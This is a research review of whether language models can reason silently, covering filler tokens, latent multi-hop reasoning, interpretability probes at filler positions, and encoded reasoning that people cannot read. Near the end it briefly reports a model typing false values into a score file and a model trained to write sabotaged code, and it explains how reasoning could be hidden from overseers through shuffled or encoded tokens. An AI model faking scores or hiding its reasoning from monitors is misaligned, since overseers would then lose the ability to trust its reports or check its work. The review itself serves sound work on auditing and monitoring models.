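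The method is called stepwise internalisation. The table shows its percentage accuracy for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | With written steps | Trained without steps | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had earlier trained an extra model to predict the hidden states of a model that wrote out its steps. This method reached 97% accuracy with four digits but only 10% with five.

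The written chain for two nine-digit numbers is 246 tokens long, far more than the model's 12 layers. This is consistent with multiplication being in TC0, since the 81 products of single digits don't depend on one another.

Stepwise internalisation worked less well on GSM8K. Mistral 7B answered 68% of the problems with written steps, 51% after stepwise internalisation and 38% when trained without steps. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%, so internalisation lost nearly all the benefit of written steps.

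The method is also fragile. GPT-2 Small could not internalise the whole chain for 11-digit numbers, though its accuracy stayed above 70% when it kept part of the chain. On seven-digit problems, training failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight. Of two runs on nine-digit problems that differed only in random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can spread the early steps across all the positions of the question but has only a few positions left for the late steps.

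In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a two-layer model and examined how it multiplied four-digit numbers. The first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the question and the partly written answer. The second layer collected the results needed for the next digit. The model had learned a shallow parallel method that used existing tokens as storage, much as the 3SUM model used dots.

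Trained without the chain of thought, the same two-layer model got fewer than 1% of the answers right, as did a 12-layer model. Both failed to learn the middle digits of the answer, which depend on many pairs. Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer model to predict each digit of the answer and the running sum behind it. It reached 99% accuracy without training on a chain of thought. Two layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training had failed to find suitable weights. A model's failure to answer without written steps is thus weak evidence that its architecture requires them.

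### Possible and common are different questions

One successful model proves that a transformer can learn to replace written steps with hidden computation. But the researchers who ran the experiments on 3SUM, parity and multiplication chose tasks with known parallel solutions, and the successful models had detailed guidance on the intermediate results. Pfau and colleagues point out that how common the skill is in language models depends on how often such problems arise in natural language and whether models learn parallel solutions from ordinary text. Experiments on specially chosen data can't measure either, so researchers have to test models trained on ordinary text.

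## What large language models can do without written reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, tested whether a large language model benefits from the content of its chain of thought or only from the extra tokens. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from school science to algebra, and replaced its chain of thought with a row of ellipses. They varied the length of the row, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the same question. The ellipses didn't raise accuracy on any set and lowered it slightly on some.

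This test was unlikely to detect a benefit from ellipses, because even written reasoning helped little on most of the sets. It raised accuracy by less than five percentage points on six of them and lowered it by nearly five on another. Written reasoning helped substantially only on the algebra problems, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and ellipses produced none of that gain.

Tests on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in the same year also found no benefit from filler. GPT-4 was a partial exception. It gained about ten points on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks.

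### Newer models do gain from filler

Contrary to this view, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in December 2025 that filler tokens helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although nobody had trained them to use filler. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that combine three facts. Greenblatt also found that models did better at mathematics when the prompt repeated the problem.

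In July 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* extended the comparison to 13 models. The two tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, modelled on Greenblatt's task, and multiplication of two four-digit numbers.

Many of these models reason in text by default. To get an immediate answer, the researchers switched off reasoning in the models' settings and put ten solved examples in the prompt, each with the answer directly after the question. Where the provider allowed it, they also started the model's reply with "Answer:", which left the model to continue with a number. In the filler condition, they put the numbers from 1 to 100 between question and answer, both in the examples and in the problem to be solved. The table shows percentage accuracy for eight of the models.

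| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
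| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Only the Claude and Gemini models in the table clearly gained on arithmetic, while several open-weight models gained on multiplication. Gains depend on the task as well as the model. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on this arithmetic, but in *Reading Between the Dots*, filler raised its score on systems of equations from 31% to 46%.

The largest gain, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic with filler, is also the least trustworthy. The model's provider doesn't let users write the start of a reply, and the researchers warn that selection effects may have distorted the result. The error margins suggest that only about a fifth as many answers were counted with filler as without it. If those answers came mostly from easier problems, the score would have risen even if the filler had no effect.

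The choice of filler also matters. The researchers tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. Opus 4.5 gained from almost all of them. Qwen3-235B gained from some kinds on multiplication when given ten examples, often the same kinds that hurt it most when given none. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. A null result with one kind of filler, like the one with ellipses in 2023, therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from another.

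The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect through training. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B soon began to use certain fillers more often, such as colours and the NATO alphabet, but they gave it no advantage that lasted at test time. Fine-tuning on examples didn't work either.

### The score without filler and the gain from it

A model's accuracy when it answers immediately, without filler, is the first measure of how much it can work out silently. Its gain from filler shows how far meaningless text can extend that ability. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplications right without filler, so filler could add almost nothing. Opus 4.5 gained at least ten points on each task with filler but still scored far below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's scores may also reflect selection effects, since its provider doesn't allow prefilled replies either.

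Even a score without filler doesn't always measure what a model can do in a single forward pass. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, and a model usually writes them over several tokens, which takes several forward passes. For a short answer, such as a two-digit sum, the score comes much closer to measuring one pass.

High accuracy on one task is also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers almost perfectly but solved fewer than one in five of the nested arithmetic problems.

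In a second task from the same experiments, a system prompt told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, it did so for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without it, and its accuracy on the other products didn't fall. The counting numbers used as filler didn't show whether the model had made the check. But the check is simple, since a product is odd only if the last digits of both numbers are odd. When the rule depended on the remainder after division by three, the rate rose only from 8.7% to 10.0%, which was not significant.

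### Combining facts silently

Questions that combine facts are a natural test of serial computation, but models can often answer them by a shortcut. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could work out that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. It could also guess the United States because that country often appears in texts about her.

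Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a set of 7,232 questions to test whether models can combine two facts without guessing the answer through a shortcut. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of them. They also removed questions whose answers could be guessed from part of a name. For each model, they counted only the questions for which it gave both facts correctly when tested on them separately, and excluded those it might have answered correctly without being given the starting point. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered through shortcuts.

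Across 41 models, success at combining two facts without written reasoning depended heavily on what linked them. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. An overall average would hide this difference, because 6,975 of the questions use a year as the link and only 166 use a country. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at combining facts without written reasoning, but their advantage was much greater with it.

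In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts, because even a search of billions of documents can't prove that a model never saw two real facts together. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included many questions that combined two such facts, answered with and without written steps. The researchers then asked the models where the spouses of other characters were born. The models did well with a chain of thought but no better than chance without one, although they knew each separate fact.

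However, the models could often combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining, for example when asked who created a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language. They also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can certainly combine two facts without written reasoning, and that the failure with two invented facts may be partly due to the artificial way the facts were taught.

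In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (October 2026) compared facts in memory with facts in the prompt by testing 15 open models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of up to six facts. For the memory condition, they checked that the model knew every fact in a chain. For the prompt condition, they gave each person or thing an invented name and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

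The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, and combined four or more facts at most 12% of the time. With the facts in the prompt, they were always right on chains of two facts and right at least 94% of the time on chains of three. On chains of six, their accuracy fell to between 4% and 29%. It rose to between 36% and 71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let the models use memory as well.

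Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. The same three models could name a neighbour of a given point almost every time, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time, even though they made no mistakes on two-fact chains in the prompt. Both tasks take two hops, but a fact chain specifies which relation to follow at each step and leads to a single answer. In the network, each point has about three neighbours, and the model must also check that its candidate isn't directly linked to the start. The number of hops is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model can do without written reasoning.

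### Why filler might help

Filler tokens might help a model recall facts, do more computation in parallel, or use its layers more efficiently. They might also have side effects that involve no extra computation on the question.

Repeating the question differs from adding dots because the second copy carries information, and every word in it can draw on the whole of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models that answered without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and made none significantly worse. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Replacing the second copy with full stops of the same length brought no improvement.

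*mmPISA-bench* (2026), a comparison across 43 languages, found that repeating the problem improved a GPT model's answers but not Claude Haiku's. Greenblatt's gains from repeating problems may therefore have a different cause from his gains with counting numbers.

Better recall can't fully explain the effect of filler. The nested arithmetic problems contain all the numbers a model needs, and so do the systems of equations on which DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 improved with filler.

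It is harder to tell whether filler tokens add parallel computation or help models use their layers better. With filler, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick improved on multiplication, which splits easily into parallel parts, but not on nested arithmetic. We would expect this if filler mainly adds parallel computation. But both models were weak at nested arithmetic to begin with, perhaps too weak for filler to help.

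Filler improved Opus 4.5's performance on nested arithmetic and Gemini 3 Pro's on chains of three facts. These gains fit the idea that filler lets a model finish each step in fewer layers, but they don't prove it, because both tasks may also have parallel solutions. A model could, for instance, look up several possible middle facts at once. A better test would fix the number of operations and vary only how many depend on earlier results. If filler helped just as much when every operation depended on the one before it, extra parallel work would be a less likely explanation.

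Balesni and colleagues found evidence against the theory that models fail to combine two facts because they store the second in earlier layers than the first. They point out that if this were the only obstacle, models should be able to combine about half of all pairs by chance. They trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed to combine them. Adding a training signal that encouraged the model to represent the name linking the two facts internally didn't help either.

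Meaningless tokens can raise accuracy even when the model can't use them to work on the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of slashes before the question, where the causal mask prevents computation at the slashes from using the question. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose by 0.2 to 5.2 points in six models. They traced the effect to the first layer, where the slashes made fewer of the network's internal signals close to zero. Changing those signals directly, without extra tokens, produced similar gains. But one model with only seven billion parameters scored 72% on the easier set, so the models probably wrote out their reasoning, and the results may not carry over to immediate answers.

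Qwen3-235B provides more direct evidence. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, and a gain on multiplication without examples remained. Work on the specific problem at the filler positions can't explain that gain. Such work seems able to explain the gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which appeared only when the filler followed the question. A single explanation is unlikely to cover all the models, and a rise in accuracy with filler isn't enough to show hidden reasoning at the filler tokens.

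### How accuracy falls as problems get longer

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, August 2026) compared immediate answers with written reasoning in three models of modest size on five ordinary benchmarks, with hypotheses registered in advance. Two benchmarks contained mathematics problems, two contained mostly factual questions, and HumanEval contained short programming tasks. For most tasks, the models could use at most 32 tokens for an immediate answer and 2,048 for a chain of thought. The table shows percentage accuracy without and then with a chain of thought.

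| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

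Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points in mathematics and at most 4.6 on the factual questions. The models might have memorised the answers to well-known mathematics problems, so Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers. Written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points.

Kurtulush had also expected written reasoning to hurt performance on the factual questions, and an early draft reported that it did. But the scoring program had been taking the first capital letter from A to D in the model's response as its answer, even when the model was only listing the options. Correcting the scoring eliminated the apparent harm.

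The one remaining significant loss is on HumanEval, where the 7-billion-parameter model fell by 28.7 points. Kurtulush calls this loss genuine but unexplained. It is weak evidence about silent computation, because even in the immediate condition the model had 256 tokens to write its program, and a program is itself a sequence of written steps. Oddly, the smaller Qwen model beat the larger one by 12 points when neither explained its code first.

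The most informative result is that accuracy without a chain of thought falls as problems require more steps. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model immediately gave the right answer to 54% of problems with up to three calculation steps, 18% of those with four to six, and 7% of those with seven or more. The last group had only 14 problems, so 7% is one correct answer. With a chain of thought, accuracy stayed above 91% in all three groups. Kurtulush reports a similar decline on HumanEval, but that evidence should be set aside because the figures for immediate answers average 15.9%, the model's score before a correction raised it to 62.2%.

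The theorems don't predict this decline, although it looks like the one they describe. Kurtulush started from Chen and colleagues' proof that a decoder can have too few layers to compute a chain of functions. For the smallest model in the study, the proof would apply only to prompts so long that the number of tokens has more than 10^34 digits, and Kurtulush accepts that it can't explain results on prompts of a few hundred tokens. The study also labels the mathematics benchmarks as P-complete, which would put them among the hardest problems in P. But P-completeness applies to families of problems that grow without limit, and GSM8K problems have only two to eight steps.

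Problems with more steps are also longer and offer more chances for error. A model that got each step right 80% of the time would solve only 21% of seven-step problems, whatever its depth. But the measured accuracy doesn't decline smoothly with each added step. It is level up to three steps and then drops by two thirds, which looks more like a limit on how many steps the model can do in one forward pass. Only 48 problems had a single step, however, so the level part of the curve is uncertain.

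The study had no filler condition, so it can't separate the effect of the information in the written steps from the effect of the extra tokens. Kurtulush acknowledges that added computation could explain the results equally well. The filler experiments make it unlikely that added computation explains most of the gap, since the reliable gains from counting numbers were around ten points and written reasoning added more than fifty. However, those experiments used different models and problems from Kurtulush's study.

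Any limit of about three steps is specific to this model and its training. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the problems with five to seven nested operations, and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of them.

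## What interpretability finds at filler positions

Higher accuracy with filler doesn't show what a model computes at the filler tokens. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports gains in closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics, but only the developers can inspect those models' hidden states. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks examined the hidden states of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at each filler position and tested whether the answer depends on those states.

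### Four tasks with known intermediate values

In each task, the model must find at least one value it never writes down, so the researchers know what to look for. The table shows percentage accuracy, first without filler and then with it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
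| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

In the last example, the model has to start from 50 and compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and the prompt also defines variables that the calculation doesn't use. Kimi K2 had an easier version with smaller constants.

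Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally on one-fact addition, but it scored about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. On two-fact addition, filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers but produced a net gain of three points, so it must also have made many correct answers wrong. Qwen 3 480B, another large open-weight model, improved slightly on letter positions but not on addition.

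Brauer and colleagues also let Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in text, write the filler itself. It followed the required format in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. The effect therefore doesn't depend on an experimenter supplying the filler.

### From the question to the filler to the answer

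Attention weights show how much each position draws on every other position. In DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gives most of its attention to the instructions and solved examples in the prompt, with or without filler. Without filler, the question's share of attention peaks at 15.8% at layer 40. With filler, the question's share at that layer falls to 3% or 4%, while the filler receives 13% if there are ten dots and 18% if there are a hundred. The filler positions attend to the question and to earlier filler.

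Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer. Attention weights alone can't show that the relay carries useful information, because a position can attend to another without using what it receives. The researchers therefore also had to read and change the hidden states.

### Reading a hidden state as if it were the last

To choose its next token, a transformer normalises the final hidden state *h* and multiplies it by a matrix *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

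lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)).

The result is a list of the tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. At a dot in the tungsten question, for example, the top token might be 74, tungsten's atomic number.

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) was an early use of the lens on filler tokens, in a small transformer trained on 3SUM. The top token at each filler position was the dot, but the lower-ranked tokens reproduced the original chain of thought. This was a favourable case for the lens if the model had learned from written chains as well as dots, as the model in Pfau and colleagues' experiment had.

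Large models can hold unwritten intermediate facts even without filler. Brauer and colleagues recount that researchers found in 2024 that a model asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" often identifies the singer internally, though the evidence that it then uses the singer to find the mother was weaker. Biran and colleagues then located the intermediate fact in early layers and the next step in later ones. They corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers by copying a hidden state from a late layer back into an earlier one. This let the model process the state through layers it had already passed, much as writing the fact down would.

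Filler spreads these values over more positions. In the tungsten question, 74 would typically appear near the start of the filler in DeepSeek V3, 6 (for carbon) at a later dot, and their sum, 80, just before the answer. With ten dots, Brauer and colleagues could read the first number most clearly at layer 50, where it was the top-ranked number in 79% of correctly answered questions. The second number was clearest at layer 51 (58%) and the sum at layer 59 (88%). The best position for reading the first number was the label "Filler:", before any of the dots.

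The lens also helps explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact question wrong, both atomic numbers were still easy to find, but the sum was among the top two numbers in only 2% of cases, compared with 22% when the answer was right. The model had usually retrieved the facts but failed to add them. With capital cities, it more often failed to retrieve the name.

Hidden states in middle layers may not use the same format as those in the final layer, so the logit lens could miss information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies *h* by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would, on average, affect the model's final hidden states. Brauer and colleagues tried this lens on DeepSeek V3. They found all three values most clearly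 at the same layers and positions as with the logit lens, and the accuracy of the two lenses differed by at most two percentage points.

### Moving hidden states between questions

A number may appear in a hidden state without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect by copying parts of the key-value cache from one question to another. Suppose the target question asks for Kierkegaard's age at death plus 96, which is 138, and the donor question asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 96, which is 165. They run the model on both questions, copy the donor's keys and values at the filler positions into the target's cache, leave the rest of the cache unchanged, and let the model answer. If the model uses what it stored at the filler positions, 165 should become more likely.

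Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. In systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. On these problems, the transplant changed the model's answer 35% of the time but produced the donor's answer only 6% of the time.

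The filler therefore affects the answer, but the answer doesn't come from the filler alone. Even before the transplant, the donor's answer ranked fairly high among the vocabulary's about 129,000 tokens, probably because it was a plausible number. The model can also attend directly to the target question, and it answers 54% of one-fact questions correctly without filler.

A more precise transplant tested whether the lens had found the right positions. With 50 dots, the prompt had 53 filler positions, including labels. At 12 of them, the lens often showed the first of the two atomic numbers. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 for all 53. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up only 12 places and never produced the donor's answer. Results for the second number were similar. This is strong evidence that the lens had found values the model uses.

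### One pass spread over many positions

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare three ways DeepSeek V3 solves systems of equations. When the model answers immediately, the intermediate values appear at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. With a written chain of thought, each value appears just before the model writes it.

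The computation at filler positions thus looks more like an ordinary single forward pass than a written derivation. This fits the limit on serial depth, because later positions can use a value computed at a filler position only in layers above the one that produced it. Each dependent step therefore has to happen in a higher layer than the step before it, as it does here.

The architecture doesn't determine how the model uses the extra positions. In theory, the model could test a different possible history at each dot. The lens shows little sign of this. When the middle variable's value wasn't the top-ranked number overall, the top number was usually another step of the same calculation, and in only 5% of cases was it unrelated to the problem. But the model might search in a format the lens can't read.

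Two-fact addition is a clearer example of parallel work. The two atomic numbers being added are easiest to read at neighbouring layers but different positions, and their sum appears several layers higher. Without filler, the model has far fewer positions after the question where it can retrieve both numbers.

Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations without adding layers to the longest path. The model therefore already had enough layers to solve the additional problems but didn't use them well without filler. However, these chains have only four dependent operations, and Brauer and colleagues didn't test longer ones to find where filler stops helping. They also present the comparison with written reasoning as a visual pattern in one task, not as proof that the model uses two different algorithms.

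### Decoding without knowing the answer

In the experiments above, the researchers already knew which values to look for, but an auditor usually wouldn't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that takes only hidden states as input and needs no training or labelled examples.

They save the hidden state at every layer and filler position and apply the logit lens to the upper half of the model, where the lens is more reliable. They subtract from each token's probability its average across all the questions at the same layer and position, which removes formatting marks and other tokens that always score highly. They then add up each token's scores over all layers and positions and keep the 50 highest. Finally, they give this list to a second language model, the judge, and ask what number or thing the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

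One list began with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". It also included "5", "Np" and "Californ" further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium.

The next table shows how often the procedure ranked the hidden value in its top two, for questions the model answered correctly. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two.

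| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

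One control tested whether the judge was guessing from general knowledge by giving it the list from a different question. Its success rate fell to about 1% or less for most tasks. Removing all the words from the two-fact lists and leaving only the numbers lowered Sonnet's score for DeepSeek V3 from 82% to 36%, about the same as with no judge. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones lowered the score to 39%.

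Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among candidates on the list rather than generating its own. The 39% suggests that it sometimes generates them, since it can recognise boron and supply the 5 from its own knowledge. The clue still comes from the hidden states, but the 82% measures everything a well-informed reader can infer from them, not just the numbers that stand out. On systems of equations, where variable names are nonsense and knowledge doesn't help, the judge adds almost nothing.

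The procedure also uses help that a real auditor might lack. The judge's instructions for two-fact addition include the fact that there are two numbers to find, and the subtraction step requires many questions in the same format. The subtraction step isn't essential, since leaving it out lowered Sonnet's two-fact addition score with ten dots only from 82% to 74%.

### Less clear results in Qwen3-235B

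In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda examined the hidden states of Qwen3-235B as it counted the variables in short pieces of code. As filler, a list of animals helped the model much more than Fibonacci numbers did. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state across the filler. At layer 75 of 94, the probe was right 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers (chance is 20%). Without filler it was right 56% of the time, so much of the information about the answer was already present, and the animals added more.

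They also copied the hidden states from the animal filler into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at layers up to 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, but by layer 70 it no longer helped. They conclude that the benefit emerges in early layers. The evidence for this is weak, because copying worked just as well at layer 0. A hidden state there contains little more than the token itself, so copying it amounts to replacing the numbers with animals. The later decline may only mean that the useful information from the filler has already reached the answer position.

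Not every gain depends on a relay. In the multiplication test where the filler couldn't attend to the question, accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, almost as much as when the filler could. A decoder would have found no information about the problem at those filler positions.

### From numbers to plans and intentions

Brauer and colleagues argue that hidden computation can still be audited, because an overseer can read hidden states as well as text. Their results support this for short, cooperative tasks in which the hidden value is a number or a name. The logit lens can't detect computation that doesn't correspond to words in the vocabulary, and their experiments didn't test whether it can reveal a plan or an intention to deceive at filler positions.

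Other researchers have found traces of plans at positions with ordinary text. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model write programs in several steps. They used the outputs of 122 attention heads, taken three tokens before the model began writing a step, to generate a description of that step. About 90% of the time, the description matched the code at least partly. Inserting the same signal into a program in another language usually made the model carry out that step there. But the prompt listed the steps, so the plan in this test was already visible in the text.

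Sen Sharma and colleagues also use the limit on depth to explain how the model keeps to its plan. They propose that the model repeatedly works out the goal from the instructions and the code so far, because carrying it forward from token to token would use up its layers. If so, a model could pursue a goal over a long text without ever writing it down, as long as it can work out the goal again each time.

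Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test closer to filler, in which Claude had to copy an unrelated sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". It also showed "manipulation" while Claude Opus 4.6 was typing false values into a score file, and "secretly" and "fraud" in a model trained to write sabotaged code.

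Single words are ambiguous evidence of a model's intent. The word "fake" appeared in the model trained for sabotage, but also when Claude read search results designed to manipulate it and when it recognised a staged test. An auditor who saw only that word couldn't tell whether the model was deceiving someone or had noticed an attempt to deceive it.

Describing a hidden state in full sentences could resolve some of this ambiguity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states as it wrote a couplet showed that it planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the line. When the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse and used the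 difference to alter the hidden state, the rhyme changed about half the time. But the descriptions can include invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty.

All these methods need access to hidden states, so usually only the developer can use them on closed models. They also require a lot of storage, and Brauer and colleagues stored about 50 megabytes for each short question. They leave open whether their procedure would still work on a model trained to spread its computation in ways that evade it.

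## Reasoning encoded in tokens that people cannot read

Encoded reasoning consists of written tokens that carry useful intermediate results in a form people cannot read. It is possible because a model that chooses its own tokens can use them to pass results from one forward pass to the next, which dots supplied by an experimenter cannot do, and the tokens need not be words that people understand. Every token is visible, unlike in latent reasoning, but seeing the tokens doesn't help an overseer who can't tell what they mean.

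### What a token can carry

A choice among *V* tokens carries at most log₂ *V* bits. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 16.6 bits, so 1,000 tokens can carry about two kilobytes. Five cups can be arranged in a row in 120 ways, so recording one arrangement takes about 6.9 bits. A single token could record two arrangements but not three, because there are 14,400 possible pairs and more than 1.7 million possible triples.

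Ordinary text uses only a small part of this capacity, because grammar and context make most tokens fairly predictable. A hidden code might also need only a small part of it. A choice between two equally natural words carries one bit, so three such choices per swap would be enough to record which of the five cups hides the ball.

A fixed-depth transformer that writes nothing but dots before its answer can solve only problems in TC0. If the standard conjectures hold, long serial computation therefore requires tokens that carry information, but no theorem shows that people must be able to read them. Suppose a transformer that solves a problem with readable steps is given a second copy of every token, used only in its reasoning, and the labels on the copies are shuffled. The weights and vectors stay the same, so the model reaches the same answers in the same number of steps, but its chain of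 thought looks like gibberish to anyone who doesn't know how the labels were shuffled.

William Merrill, who worked on several of the proofs, also says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. The article also describes a 2025 experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, in which replacing a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower its accuracy on a formal reasoning task. The replacement steps may have served as filler, or the model may not have needed any steps, so the result doesn't show that the model used a private code.

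### Rewording the chain

If a model hides results in its choice of words, rewording the text should destroy them and lower the model's accuracy. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by having a second model, which couldn't see the question, paraphrase the beginning of a chain of thought. They didn't paraphrase the end because it usually states the answer. The original model then finished the chain and answered. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all eight sets of questions. However, written reasoning had helped little or not at all on every set except the algebra problems, so the other sets had little or no benefit that a hidden code could explain. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a later forum post, suggests that such tests might give different results on newer models, some of which can use filler tokens.

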